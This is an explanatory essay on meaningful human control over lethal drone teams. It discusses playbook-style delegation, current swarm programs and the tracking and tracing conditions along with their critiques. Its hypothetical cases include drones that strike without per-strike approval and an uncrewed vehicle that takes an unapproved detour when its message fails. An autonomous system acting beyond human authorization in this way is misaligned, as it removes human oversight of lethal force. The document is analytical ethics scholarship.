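# Meaningful human control over lethal drone teams: the tracking and tracing conditions

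## How a person authorizes a drone team to use lethal force

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over a weapon that should keep people responsible for what it does. The phrase dates from 2013 and is used in the international debate over autonomous weapons. The concept has become harder to apply as armed forces move from single drones to drone teams, in which several uncrewed vehicles divide a task among themselves under one operator. The operator can state a goal and some limits, approve the mission once, and let software choose and time individual strikes.

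The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven hold that people control a system such as a drone team only if it responds to human reasons and its effects trace back to someone who understood it. To apply that test, one first has to know what the person authorizing force approves and what that approval leaves undecided.

### Calling a play

The most useful account of such approvals comes from research on automation. Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with machines, had argued since at least 1999 that operators should command automation the way a supervisor delegates to a human subordinate. In 2007, Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out the design of "delegation interfaces", modeled on a sports team's playbook. Miller explains in *Trust and Delegation* (2014) that a play gives a short label to a goal and a partly constrained set of methods. In the "Hail Mary" of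 American football, many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws long to one of them. The team can run that play correctly in endless ways, but some ways of gaining ground, such as carrying the ball, would not count as running it. A person who calls the play without further instructions tells the team to do what it thinks best, as long as the result is still a Hail Mary.

A play for machines is a stored plan that a person calls up by name, fills in with a goal, limits and assigned vehicles, and authorizes as a whole. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for teams of uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator first chooses one of three missions, such as "Airfield Denial". The software already stores the mission's general sequence, which is to fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps suppressing air defenses along the way. The operator must then supply a target,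 a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and may choose the aircraft or leave that choice open. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", a planning program completes the plan or reports that it cannot, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. Another program makes small adjustments during the flight. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. Miller presented the prototype as a proof of concept, without rigorous trials on human operators, though experiments with similar interfaces were under way by then.

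Miller distinguishes five ways of instructing a subordinate, and an operator can combine them. The operator can name a goal, prescribe a plan, list things to avoid, list things that must happen, or state priorities by which the machines can rank outcomes that nobody planned for. Naming a goal gives the machines the most discretion, because the operator sets the goal and its limits and the machines choose how to achieve it.

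A single command covers more when an operator calls a play than when an operator steers a drone. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an operator who wants a picture of a target. The operator can send an aircraft from waypoint to waypoint, or can order "Overfly" and let the planner choose the aircraft and the route. A pilot who steers one armed drone by remote control makes all of these choices and also releases the weapon.

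Approving each strike is a separate matter that concerns permission more than detail. Miller grades the authority that a supervisor can delegate. With full authority, the machine need not report back. Under an "override" arrangement, it proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes, and under an "approval" arrangement, it may plan but must wait for approval before it acts. Different parts of one mission can carry different grades. A commander could therefore let a drone team search on its own authority and still require a person's approval before every weapon release. A play removes the human from the individual strike only if the authorizer gives the strike the same freedom as the search. Military planners have reasons to do so, since a dozen vehicles in the air may request approval all at once, and their requests cannot get through when the enemy jams the radio link.

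### Twelve drones, one approval

In a hypothetical case, one operator with twelve drones calls a play to find and destroy mobile air-defense launchers. The operator fills in an area of 6 by 4 km, a time limit of 40 minutes, and a list of protected sites from which the drones must stay 300 m away. The team must stop if the operator recalls it. The operator then approves the play and becomes its authorizer, the commander or operator whose approval starts a lethal play.

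Twelve is an ambitious but plausible number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an offensive military swarm that takes commands in a similar way, and cites earlier work in which one operator could command between eight and twelve robots at once.

The approval leaves at least these choices to the team:

- how to divide up the 24 square kilometers, and which drone searches which part;
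- whether an object that the sensors pick up is a launcher of the kind the play covers;
- which launcher to strike first, if there are several;
- which drone strikes, and at what moment;
- whether a launcher needs a second strike;
- how to share out the work again when a drone drops out;
- whether to hold back because something near a launcher has changed since the approval.

"Choice" here means only that software computes an answer and acts on it without asking a person.

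In the Airfield Denial prototype, the operator had to supply the target, an airfield, which doesn't move. The authorizer of the twelve-drone play instead supplies a description for recognizing launchers and an area to search. When the play is approved, it is possible that nobody knows whether the area contains any launchers, how many there are, or where they are.

Like anyone who delegates, the authorizer also leaves much unsaid. Miller points out that nobody has to tell football players not to shoot their opponents, because the players share a "backplane", a background of rules and priorities that extends well beyond the playbook. Machines have only the parts of it that engineers have built in, such as a drone's return to a set point when it loses the control signal. The twelve-drone order comes with a list of protected sites, but it doesn't mention a field hospital that opened this morning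 or a launcher crew trying to surrender. A good infantry platoon would need no instruction on either. The authorizer also hasn't stated any priorities, such as how much risk to bystanders is justified to destroy one more launcher.

Recall gives the authorizer something like Miller's override, but it stops all twelve drones even when only one strike may be in doubt. It works only while the radio link works, and only if the authorizer learns in time that there is a reason to use it.

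### Present programs

Ukrainian forces already use a small version of this arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 2, 2025 that for much of the previous year they had been attacking Russian positions with drones that coordinate through software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarized the report, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carried it in full. Analysts told the Journal that this was the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight. In a common operation, the operator gives the drones a zone to search for an enemy position and commands them to engage once they spot it. A reconnaissance drone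 maps the route. Two drones carrying small bombs follow, and the software determines which of them releases its load and when. Three people run such a mission, which would otherwise require nine.

Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. This is consistent with the officer's account only if pulling the trigger means giving the command to engage, which the operator does before the drones have found the position. The evidence comes from a vendor and one serving officer, and Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Journal that the operations fall short of what many would consider a full swarm. Even so, three drones are enough to raise the problem, because the human decides before the drones sight the target.

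The Pentagon wants the same thing for larger and more mixed groups. On January 13, 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a whole fleet. In the announcement (DIU, 2026), Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a partner in the challenge, says he wants people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". This is close to Miller's list of delegation methods. The motive is largely manpower, because commanders cannot spare a person for every drone (Defense One, *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, 2026). DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026)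 cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX and its AI company xAI entered the contest.

The designers of a stored play can fix its range of behavior and test it in advance. An orchestrator builds its plan from whatever the commander says, so the authorizer may be approving something that no one has run before. Donovan also wants the human, "the ethical decision maker", to keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. That will be difficult when connections come and go, as the DIU expects in guidance to bidders quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). The guidance also requires displays that prevent "false assumptions of control".

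A second Pentagon effort, Swarm Forge, ran its first experiment on January 8, 2026, a staged test in which a lead drone and three others struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the official video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit, while Auterion, whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reported that by the end of March the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had issued a solicitation to take the project further.

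On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the US forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also promised new career paths for "autonomous warfighters". But the orchestrator is supposed to let an ordinary servicemember command a fleet without special training, so it is unclear how much the typical authorizer will know.

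The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and a new unified command needs legislation. In a November 30 memo, the officials in charge set January 7, 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army has meanwhile created its own autonomy command (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). Each of the other services will add a component command too (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

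### Control over what?

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a dispute over the move from approving each strike to approving whole missions. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned systems. It described an aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who can then authorize an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

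In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British organization Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which it said would require at least three things. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing any specific object as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

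UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". It also records that others who adopted the phrase soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", so a speaker might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic sides with Article 36's original wording and wants humans to control individual attacks as well as overall operations. For a drone team, the choice of what the human must control is decisive. The person who authorizes the twelve-drone play plainly has some control over the operation.

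The demand for human control stems from a worry about what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow considers whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible, and rejects each option. The more the machine acts on reasons of its own, the less fair it is to blame those who built it or sent it out, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold a machine to account. Because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Sparrow argues that requiring human approval for every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but the military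 pressures that produce autonomous weapons also push armies to drop that requirement.

Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than twelve drones looking for launchers, and does not extend the argument to ordinary "fire and forget" weapons. But a drone team could open a responsibility gap without that much independence. Miller writes that delegation is a kind of contract in which the supervisor promises not to blame a subordinate who stays within the delegated space. This works fairly well between people, because a soldier who does something monstrous within the letter of an order can still be blamed. Suppose the drones destroy a launcher with a family sheltering beside it, without breaking any of their limits. Nobody can sensibly blame the software, and the authorizer can truthfully say they did not know about the family.

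Article 36 left a little room for bulk approval by accepting that one attack may include several target objects. But it held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require timely consideration of the target, its surroundings and the expected effects. Suppose the team finds five launchers, the last of them half an hour after the approval and several kilometers from the first. The authorizer approved the play once, before the drones had found any of the launchers. It is unclear whether this was one attack on five targets or five attacks that no person considered, and whether, in either case, approving the play counts as control over each strike.

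## What the tracking and tracing conditions require

Whether one approval gives a person control over every strike that follows depends on what control is. Article 36 defined control by listing what people must know and do before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started instead with the control people have over their own actions. Philosophers who study moral responsibility had already developed detailed theories of this control, because it is usually fair to blame people only for what they control.

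### From a mind to a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has ordinary causes. Compatibilists look at the process that produced an action, and that process may include machines. If responsibility instead required a human power to act free of causes, handing a decision to a machine might be enough to remove that responsibility.

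The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out such a theory in 1998. They call the control that makes a person responsible "guidance control", and it has two parts. First, the mechanism that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. It must enable the person to recognize strong reasons for or against acting in a good range of situations, and it must be able to lead them to act on those reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who would be easy to rescue and recognize that they ought to help, but still be unable to leave the house. Whether a mechanism is responsive depends on how it would operate if the reasons were different, even if the person could not have brought those other situations about.

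The mechanism must also be the person's own, which it becomes when they take responsibility for it. To do so, they must recognize, based on evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it. Brainwashed people fail this requirement. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can meet it, because they know the method is random and cannot blame the coin for the result.

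The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-founded belief may not be knowledge. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, turns off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Federer does win, but the fan was watching the previous year's final, which the BBC was showing after rain interrupted the match while the fan was making coffee. For Nozick, a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, the person would not believe it if it were false, and the person would believe it if it were true. The fan fails the third condition, since they would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. A belief tracks the facts, much as a thermometer tracks the temperature, if it meets all four conditions.

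Software can fail in the same way. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that recognized launchers by their camouflage nets could do well in trials and then attack a farmer's covered tractor.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combined the two theories and applied them beyond a single mind. Some philosophers argue that human thinking extends into the tools people use. If so, a weapon can be part of the mechanism through which people act, and Fischer and Ravizza's requirements apply to the people and machines together. In the twelve-drone play, the mechanism includes the drones, the authorizer, the display, the engineers who wrote the play, and the training and rules for using it. The drones need not understand any reasons on their own, although some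 philosophers think that a machine's inability to act for reasons rules out control.

### The tracking condition

The tracking condition adapts the requirement that a mechanism respond to reasons. A system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This must hold however many layers of software, models or devices separate a person from the system's effects, including lethal ones.

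The tracking condition has two parts. First, what the people believe and what the system represents must depend on the facts. For example, the system would report children at the target if there were any, and would not if there were none. Second, the system's behavior must depend on moral reasons, so that it would act differently if the reasons were different. Probabilistic software can meet the condition, but someone has to set a threshold for how reliable it must be.

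Suppose a bus stops beside a launcher after the authorizer has approved the play. The first link holds if the sensors detect the bus and the software treats it as something that may carry civilians. The second holds if the team then delays the strike until the bus has driven away. A team that recognizes the bus but strikes on schedule breaks the second link. If the team holds fire only because a battery is low, it hasn't tracked the reason to spare the passengers, even though they survive.

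The words "demonstrably and verifiably" mean that someone must be able to show that the team's behavior depends on the right things, and a good record alone does not show this. Testers can show it for a stored play by varying the scene and watching what the team does, but this is harder for an orchestrator's new plans.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. They may be the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers as well as the operator's. A drone team that will not strike within 300 m of a protected site, even if the authorizer now wants it to, may still be under human control because it responds to the reasons of the people who wrote the rule. Someone must decide which reasons are relevant and how responsive the system must be to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral question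 and that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

A system can meet the condition through limits on where it operates, as well as through better software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could run in a separate lane. A commander could similarly restrict the play to an area that civilians have left. The team would then need little skill at telling civilians from soldiers, as long as civilians stayed out.

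### The tracing condition

People are sometimes responsible for things they do while unable to control themselves. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to drive properly at the time, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the driver's decision to drink before driving. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver, responsibility would trace back to the stranger. The tracing condition extends this idea to cases involving several people and a machine.

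For a system to be under meaningful human control, its actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs it or interacts with it. That person must have a part in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system, and must

- (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
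- (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that other people may justifiably judge them in moral terms, for example by blaming them, given their own role and what the system does in the world.

The same person must satisfy both clauses. For example, the engineers might know that the software often makes mistakes about vehicles parked under trees, but think the army is responsible for choosing targets. The authorizer might accept responsibility for the strikes, but believe the software can identify vehicles through leaves. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but neither meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody intended to misuse the weapon.

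For the understanding that the tracing condition requires, it is enough that an authorizer is in a position to understand the system, so they cannot escape responsibility by not reading the manual. The condition does not list Fischer and Ravizza's evidence requirement separately, but "proper" understanding presumably includes it.

Clause (a) leaves open how well someone must understand a system. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves or whether one needs an expert's knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski thinks the framework is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different kinds of technology. For weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a demanding list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general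 would have to consider its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could operate lawfully in that battlespace, whether the mission might need closer supervision, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, how well it would resist tampering, and how much training its operators had. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that requiring commanders to assess all of this would make them able to do it. They also doubted clause (b), because people who rely on computers may feel less responsible for the results.

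Responsibility can also trace back to a failure to check. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots must find out beforehand whether their aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this and then cannot avoid a collision may be responsible despite being helpless at the time. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks feasible. Before approving the play, an authorizer would therefore have to ask how the team handles a bus beside a launcher, and the makers of the interface would have to provide a way to find out. The tracing condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

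### Being in the loop

A person can take part in every strike and still lack meaningful control. Suppose an operator must approve each strike, and twelve requests arrive within a minute, each with a blurred image. The operator approves them all but can't tell a good request from a bad one. A reason against a strike then has little chance of changing the outcome, so the tracking condition fails. If the operator also overestimates what the software can recognize, and nobody else along the chain has the required understanding, the tracing condition fails too.

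A person can also have control in the moral sense without being near the strike in space or time. In the legal debate, some writers wanted a human to initiate each attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda argued that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if no operator is involved in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda about distance, but object that existing procedures cannot guarantee the understanding that tracing requires. They also judge that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings. They base this on what the machines could do at the time, and leave open that highly autonomous weapons might one day be under such control if armies restricted them to suitable operations.

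Neither condition requires humans to have the final say over a weapon's lethal choices, a point some later summaries miss. For example, *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) presents the account's main principle as such a requirement. If either condition did require this, a play that leaves individual strikes to the drones would fail automatically, and there would be no need to examine how the team behaves or what the authorizer understands.

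Meaningful human control also does not guarantee that a system does good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that this attack meets both conditions. The weapon does not respond to many moral reasons, but it acts in line with the commander's reasons, and the commander knows what it will do. The attack is wrong, and the commander is clearly culpable.

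Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call each condition necessary but do not claim that the two together are sufficient. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, and Veluwenkamp (2022) also describe them as necessary. Other later authors sometimes write as if meeting both were enough, without arguing for it. If the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, a lethal play that fails either one is not under meaningful human control, and a play that meets both might still not be. For example, someone could understand a drone team perfectly and have no means of stopping it.

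### Which reasons count

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed arranging the reasons that a system might track on a scale from proximal to distal. As Veluwenkamp explains, proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action. For example, a driver's proximal reason for steering right is that she intends to leave the highway. Her more distal reasons are that she wants to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. The moral and legal norms of a society are at the distal end.

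In the twelve-drone play, the authorizer has distal reasons, such as opening a route for friendly aircraft, and a plan to destroy the launchers in the area. But nobody forms the proximal intention to strike a particular launcher at a particular moment. A pilot who releases a weapon forms that intention and can check it against the mission's purpose. In the play, software has to produce an action that fits the reasons further up the scale.

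As a simple illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose that a system should respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and should follow the most proximal reason that passes this test. Kozlovski retells their example of Lucy, who wants to drive her automated car herself. The car lets her until she fails to slow down for an obstruction, then takes over because her safety is the more distal reason. A drone team could apply the same rule to a last-minute order that would break the limits of the play. But many of the hardest conflicts in war are between distal reasons, such as winning a battle and sparing civilians, and distance from the action doesn't show which matters more.

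Veluwenkamp's more basic objection is that intentions and plans are not, strictly speaking, reasons, and that "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favor of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. This distinction is independent of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, because people can be mistaken about both their immediate and their distant reasons.

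An authorizer is especially likely to be mistaken because they approved the play before the drones found anything. If a family is sheltering beside a launcher and the authorizer believes the area is empty, the authorizer's motivating reasons favor the strike. The family's presence is a normative reason against it, whether or not anyone knows they are there. If tracking concerned only motivating reasons, a team that killed the family could satisfy the tracking condition.

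Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, as it does in the theories of individual responsibility behind the account. Drug addicts respond to their own desires when they take another dose, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Some philosophers think that a person's reasons always depend on their motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so it would still be a mistake to build a system that tracks what its users actually want.

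This correction creates a further problem for supporters of the account who use tracking to identify who is responsible. They hold that a system is under the control of the people whose reasons it follows, but many moral theories hold that normative reasons are the same for everyone. On a utilitarian view, the harm to the family is a reason for the authorizer, the programmer and the defense minister alike. A team that holds fire for that reason is not following any one of them in particular, so tracking cannot show which of them is in control.

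Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters of the account could deny that reasons are shared in this way, but it would then conflict with widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for the tracking condition. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility, which is the option Veluwenkamp prefers. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

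This solution suits drone teams because it separates a test of the team's behavior from a test of the people behind it. It also seems to change the verdict on the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. The weapon serves the commander's motives but does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack, so it fails the tracking condition, though the commander is still responsible through tracing. This is more plausible than the original verdict, on which a weapon can meet the tracking condition by serving a war criminal's aims. But a person can now be fully responsible for what a weapon does without having meaningful human control over it, and the account was supposed to connect responsibility with control.

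### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski doubts that a system should track every normative reason and nothing else. Most passengers would object to a self-driving car that refused to take a gambler to the casino because the trip is a bad idea, and most armies would object to drones that refused a lawful but unwise attack. Someone would have to limit the kinds of reasons that the system may consider.

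Kozlovski mainly argues that reasons often fail to single out one best action, even when everyone knows the relevant facts. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinetist. Neither may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and gives a military case. Soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages or bad conditions, and the officer in charge has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Several responses may be defensible. Kozlovski finds it absurd to suppose that software could assign each consideration a precise weight and calculate the ideal response.

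A drone team may face similar choices. Striking a launcher beside a farmhouse could kill two people in the house, while waiting for the launcher to move could get an aircrew killed. Either choice may be defensible if the risks are uncertain enough. According to Kozlovski, existing versions of the tracking condition do not deal with such cases. Veluwenkamp's normative reasons often leave the choice open. The scale of proximal and distal reasons would help only if each reason had a numerical value, and there may be no common unit for these values.

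Tracing also becomes harder. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of responsibility: being open to blame, being able to justify a decision, and having made the value judgment that the decision expresses. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B and mentions A's age. A doctor may be able to see that this is not a bad reason, which might be enough to make the doctor open to blame. To justify the decision, the doctor would need to know how the system weighed all the considerations favoring each patient. And if the designers settled that trade-off, they made the value judgment, not the doctor. An authorizer would be in much the same position if the drones struck the launcher beside the farmhouse, except that the doctor at least sees the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

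The objection applies only to open cases, where the reasons don't settle what to do. If a launcher crew is clearly surrendering, the reasons do settle it, and a team that fires has failed to track them. In an open case, a team might respond well enough to reasons by taking any of the defensible options, but no person would have made the choice. Kozlovski mentions two ways to decide such cases and leaves it to future research to fit them into the framework. One is to adopt a more precise version of the standard, even if the choice of version is arbitrary. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks a rational agent can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. An authorizer could do something similar in advance by stating priorities, which is one of Miller's five ways to instruct a subordinate. The twelve-drone play includes no such priorities, so the software's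 designers have in effect set them.

### Turning the conditions into requirements

An engineer cannot do much with an instruction to make drones responsive to moral reasons, and some critics think the whole concept of meaningful human control is too vague to use in regulation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, tried to make it more concrete. They brainstormed what might satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions and grouped the results into four properties. Their examples are automated vehicles and hiring software. The right-hand column below shows how the properties apply to the drones.

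| Property | What it requires | In the twelve-drone play |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | An explicit account of the situations in which the system can and ought to operate, and software that stays within them | The search area, time limit and protected sites, along with conditions such as "no civilians near the launcher" |
| Compatible representations | People and machines have pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits that fit together | The authorizer and the software apply "launcher" to the same objects |
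| Ability and authority | People have enough authority to match their responsibility, and enough ability to match their authority | An authorizer who answers for the strikes can recall the team in time |
| Explicit links | People know they are responsible when they make morally important decisions, and investigators can readily find the human decisions behind any outcome | The authorizer knows what approval entails, and a log connects each strike to the approval and to the design of the play |

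The first property builds on a practice in the car industry, where manufacturers specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to what the system ought to do. They admit that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and that their boundaries will stay blurred, so people must be able to decide when the system should depart from them. A drone can fairly easily stay within a boundary on a map, but a limit such as "no civilians near the launcher" depends on the same uncertain recognition that made the tracking condition difficult. Kozlovski adds that reasons can leave a choice open even within these limits.

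The third property adds the power to intervene, which the original conditions mention only indirectly. If the enemy jams the radio link, the authorizer still has the authority to recall the team but can no longer do so. Blaming the authorizer for failing to send a signal that could not arrive would be unfair. But the authorizer may still be responsible for having approved the play when jamming was likely, just as the drunk driver is responsible for drinking.

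Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property may demand more than the 2018 tracing condition, which requires only one person with the right understanding. Under the fourth property, everyone who makes morally significant decisions about the system's design, deployment or use should have that understanding, and their decisions must be recorded. These records are valuable after a bad strike, but they can't make up for understanding that nobody had. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but say they may not be sufficient. Each property is also a matter of degree, and the researchers do not say how much of each is enough.

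In a more recent proposal, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) considers everyone who can influence a system. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, along with related ideas such as the certification of operators and machines, and arrived at nine principles, including tracking and tracing. Other principles are wide consultation during design, a clear division of roles between human and machine, and redundancy, meaning backups in case something fails. Calvert notes that redundancy was not part of the existing theory.

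The framework arranges people and organizations in three layers. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are closest to the action. Designers, manufacturers and trainers come next, along with the machine's operating environment. Governments, regulators and society at large are furthest away. To apply the framework, analysts identify the parts of the system, work out who can influence it from nearby and from a distance, draw the chain of control connecting those people to the machine, and then examine how human reasons enter the design. For the twelve drones, the diagram would include the officers who wrote the rules of engagement and the instructors who taught the authorizer, none of whom are present when the play runs.

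Calvert also describes how control can improve over time. Designers can update the software and instructors can retrain the user, both deliberate changes made from a distance. Closer to the operation, the user gains experience, and a machine that learns may adapt by itself. In weapons, this self-adaptation can also weaken control. If drones keep learning after an authorizer trains with them in spring, the authorizer may no longer understand them in autumn, and clause (a) of the tracing condition would then be in doubt.

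The framework synthesizes earlier work, and Calvert illustrates it with a short example from medical diagnosis rather than testing it on a working system. It is most useful for tracing, because it helps to identify the people who should have the necessary knowledge and ability. Calvert concedes that tracking is "more difficult to capture" and leaves how to achieve it technically outside the paper's scope. An army that completed the framework's whole diagram would still need another way to check whether its drones hold fire when, for example, a bus stops beside a launcher.

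## The view that an authorized play can meet both conditions

In an ordinary air strike, the person who releases the bomb may know little about the target, and other people make most of the important decisions beforehand. Supporters of delegated force often argue that if people can control that strike, they can also control one that a drone team carries out under an approved play.

### Control before the trigger

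Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, describes such a strike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot sets out on a cloudy, rainy night to bomb a military compound. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm and recommended weapons. The pilot flies within range of the compound and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it. The bombs then steer themselves by satellite.

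Clouds hide the compound, so the pilot probably never sees it. Because the expected harm to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask permission before striking. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the attack is legal.

Article 36 has said that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not human control in any substantive sense. By that standard, a routine mission with a human in the cockpit might fail. Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask how the military organization as a whole controls its targeting decisions. Many people share that control, including those who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and impose restrictions. Some of them finish their work before anyone has considered which weapon to use. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes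 a similar point with a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. Public discussion there focuses on the operator, but the article argues that it should also consider the designers and the campaign planner who allowed the weapon into that area.

On this view, less control is lost than it seems when no pilot presses the switch. But the comparison is weaker for the twelve drones, because in the pilot's case people had approved the particular compound. The launcher play is closer to what armed forces call dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets found or selected too late to plan for. Ekelhof notes that pilots on these missions are told only what they need to know, which sometimes excludes even the type of target. Even so, somebody briefs the pilot when a target comes up, whereas nobody considers any particular launcher in the launcher play.

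Armies also have a doctrine for leaving choices to subordinates. The US Army calls its version mission command and defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation", as Stenson and Crisco (2019) report in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The commander explains an operation's purpose and intended result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The practice goes back to the Prussian army. According to The Lightning Press' *Mission command*, a summary of the Army's doctrine, the Army delegates these decisions because no plan can cover every possibility and no one person knows enough to make every important decision in combat.

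In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want commanders to direct machines in much the same way. They argue that close supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. In their fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a hospital. The commander compares three routes, chooses a partly covered one and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

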